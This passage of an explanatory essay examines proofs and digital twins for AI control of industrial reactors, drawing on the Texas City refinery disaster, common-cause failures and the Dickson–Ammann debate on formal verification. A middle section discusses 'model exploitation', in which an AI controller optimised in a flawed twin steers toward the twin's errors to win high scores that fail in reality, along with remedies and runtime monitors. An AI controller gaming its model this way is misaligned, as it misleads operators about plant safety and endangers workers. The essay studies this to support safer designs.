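The calculation of how often the reactor's tank would burst assumed that the shutdown system and the relief valve fail independently. That assumption does not hold for common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components.

Suppose a tank has two high-level alarms, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a shared cause, such as a clogged pipe that feeds both, the chance that both fail is

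$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

or about one in 900. Adding more alarms of the same kind on the same pipe can never bring it below one in 1,000.

The crew at Texas City was supposed to have three ways to learn that the tower was too full. The transmitter had an alarm, which sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on all day. The crew learned little from it, because operators usually filled the tower past the alarm level during a start-up to avoid running out of liquid. A second alarm with its own switch should have sounded at 7.9 feet, but it didn't because its parts were worn. The tower also had sight glasses, which are windows for viewing the liquid, but they had been too dirty to see through for years.

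The three devices had different faults, but CSB found that leaking isolation valves had hindered repairs to all of them. Technicians can work on an instrument only if these valves isolate it from the process. BP replaced the valves for the transmitter and sight glasses during the shutdown, then restarted the tower without repairing or cleaning the instruments. The dirty glasses also made the transmitter's error harder to find, because technicians needed to see the level to check the calibration. At Taum Sauk, too, a backup that didn't use the faulty sensors failed for separate reasons.

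A twin can add a common cause of failure. If the controller, the twin and the runtime monitor all read the same transmitter, an error in it affects all three. Wang and colleagues warn of similar common-mode failures when a model that predicts the future shares data with the model that evaluates it. A twin provides a useful check on a sensor only if it can estimate the measured quantity without that sensor.

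### Events missing from the equations

Some failures change which equations apply. If the wall between the reactor and its jacket cracks, cooling water leaks into the tank. The heat balance has no term for this leak, and adjusting its parameters can't add one, just as new gains could not have fixed the 1996 grid model. The residual may show that something is wrong, but the twin can't predict what will happen next. The fallback controller may make matters worse, because it opens the cooling valve fully and forces more water through the crack. The model also leaves out fires beside the tank and the collapse of its supports.

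Engineers can add the failures they know about to the model. For example, it could allow for the tank wall cracking at any moment, and the controller would then have to keep the tank safe with water leaking in. This makes the proof harder, and it still covers only the failures the engineers included.

In 2003 BP identified the top 80 major accident risks at its Texas City refinery, and none involved the unit that later exploded or its blowdown drum. According to CSB, a safety review of the unit's relief system concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario because the level transmitter and alarm would prevent it. Yet nobody classified those instruments as critical to safety, and they were poorly maintained. A twin's designers could make the same mistake by leaving out an event because an instrument is supposed to prevent it.

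Redesigning a plant can reduce the number of unknowns. In 2014, the American Petroleum Institute revised its guidance on relief systems after a recommendation from the CSB. The CSB reports that the guidance now requires inherently safer alternatives to releasing material into the air where a flammable vapour cloud could explode. One alternative is a flare, which burns the vapour as it comes out. A plant with an adequate flare has much less need to model how a cloud would drift and where it might meet a running engine.

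### Why an AI controller finds the twin's errors

The errors described so far would exist under any controller. An AI controller adds another problem, which researchers call model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a controller optimised inside an imperfect model finding situations where the model is wrong and using them to achieve high scores that don't carry over to reality. Choosing the best prediction from many is enough to cause this, without any intent.

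Suppose the AI can run the reactor in 1,000 ways, all of which would actually produce a peak of 108 °C. The twin's prediction for each has an independent random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the AI chooses the way with the lowest predicted peak, that prediction will be about 3.2 °C too low on average. The twin's typical accuracy therefore understates the risk, because choosing the lowest prediction favors large errors in the dangerous direction.

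*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank controllers in the wrong order. It also notes, citing robotics work going back to 1995, that controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploit differences between the simulation and real physics.

The effect can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual scores on a simulated task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and found only small differences in ten test runs for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that this is because the controller looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. That is encouraging for a fallback arrangement, where the twin has to predict only the next step or two under the AI's control, but less relevant to an AI that plans a day's production in advance.

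Evidence from real equipment is harder to interpret. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes an AI controller that issued new commands every three minutes and ran stably both in a calibrated simulation and on the real system. But several calibrated parameters were at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, which they took as a sign of errors in the model or the measurements. The real tests also began from different states, which makes the scores hard to compare. Controllers don't inevitably exploit a twin's errors, but a controller can run stably on a twin whose errors nobody has located.

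If the twin allows everything the plant can do, an AI controller can't invalidate the proof by exploiting the twin's errors, because the proof already covers the worst case. Exploitation matters when engineers derived the error bounds from a sample. A twin that covers 99 per cent of recorded behaviour may cover much less of what the plant does under an AI that steers it towards the other 1 per cent.

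One remedy is to train the controller to assume bad outcomes in conditions where the model is uncertain. MOReL, a 2020 method described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, treats a highly uncertain step as the end of the run, so the controller learns to avoid it. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to compare the predictions of several models. Predictions from the two versions of the reactor's twin agree at 80 °C but differ at 110 °C, which would lead a controller trained this way to avoid high temperatures. But if every version omits the same mechanism, their predictions can agree and all be wrong.

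Another approach is to vary the simulator's parameters during training. *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) found, with a simple consumer robot, that this made a controller robust over a wider range but increased the mismatch between simulation and reality near the robot's nominal parameters. Adding a constraint during training reduced this side effect and made the real robot more stable.

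*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), which concerns data centres, relies on updating the twin. Its bounds on a controller's performance depend on

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T_u}\right]$$

where $T_u$ is the number of steps before the controller enters a region in which the twin is badly wrong, and $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. New data should shrink that region and tighten the bounds. For safety, this formula has a weakness. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, entering the region after ten steps counts as 0.90, but entering it after 1,000 steps counts as only 0.00004. With one step a minute, an accident the next day would barely affect the result. The region near a runaway also won't shrink if a well-run plant never collects data there.

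Fixed limits on the operating envelope are simpler and, unlike the penalty used to train the TCV tokamak's controller, can rule out a command altogether. They also leave the AI fewer options, and so fewer prediction errors to exploit. If the AI in the example above had ten options instead of 1,000, the chosen prediction would be too low by about 1.5 °C instead of 3.2 °C.

### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

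Andrew Dickson made the broadest case against proofs about physical systems in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Ammann's essay is partly a reply to it. He mainly criticized the proposals by Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro.

Much of the critique concerns the open world. Dickson argues that the AI threats people worry about most, such as new viruses and misinformation, are too complex to model. Predicting what a virus will do to someone might require simulating a whole human body. In 2022, the most advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that a proof could address a narrower question, such as whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. She also says that the approach is not a full answer to AI risk and probably won't produce safe chatbots. The dispute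 matters little for a reactor because its safety specification is a temperature.

Dickson's first objection still applies to a closed plant. Proofs are about symbols, so they can give guarantees only about rough approximations of a physical system, over short periods. Dickson gives the example of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

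Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can consist only of a bound, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, and a proof can use that bound if it holds in the real system. A monitor and a backup controller would handle mistakes. Dickson also accuses the approach's supporters of expecting failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

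Ammann's reply is right about the logic, but her own example shows how much work remains. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but a proof would need a certified error bound, which, as Ammann says, the simplification lacked.

Dickson also argues that nobody can measure starting conditions completely enough, and Ammann answers that a bound on them is often sufficient. Ammann has the better argument for a closed plant, because nobody needs to know where every molecule in the tank is. But the bound has to contain the true value, and at Texas City a reasonable bound around the reading would not have done so.

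Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models of the physical world. AI has since become very good at proofs. A reactor's designers already have the basic equations, so they depend less on AI for modelling than a virologist would. They mostly lack measurements of their own tank.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and narrow enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration. The diluted reactor is a small counterexample on paper, because its 105 °C limit is useful and follows from a few facts that engineers can test. It is also an unusually easy case, because the engineers changed the plant to make the proof short. Hatfield-Dodds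 adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but a proof about a twin still needs a monitor to check whether the plant still behaves as the proof assumes.

Dickson's last objection, the one most relevant to closed facilities, is that even if a proof about a machine is correct, the actual machine may differ from the one in the proof because of a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, and doubts that AI companies would allow it. A plant's owner doesn't face this obstacle because it can inspect the plant at any time. At Texas City, BP could have compared the transmitter's data sheet with the liquid in the tower on any day in the six years it had owned the refinery. A simpler proof would also leave less to inspect. For the diluted reactor, one of the main tasks would be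 testing the strength of every delivery of feed before it reached the tank.
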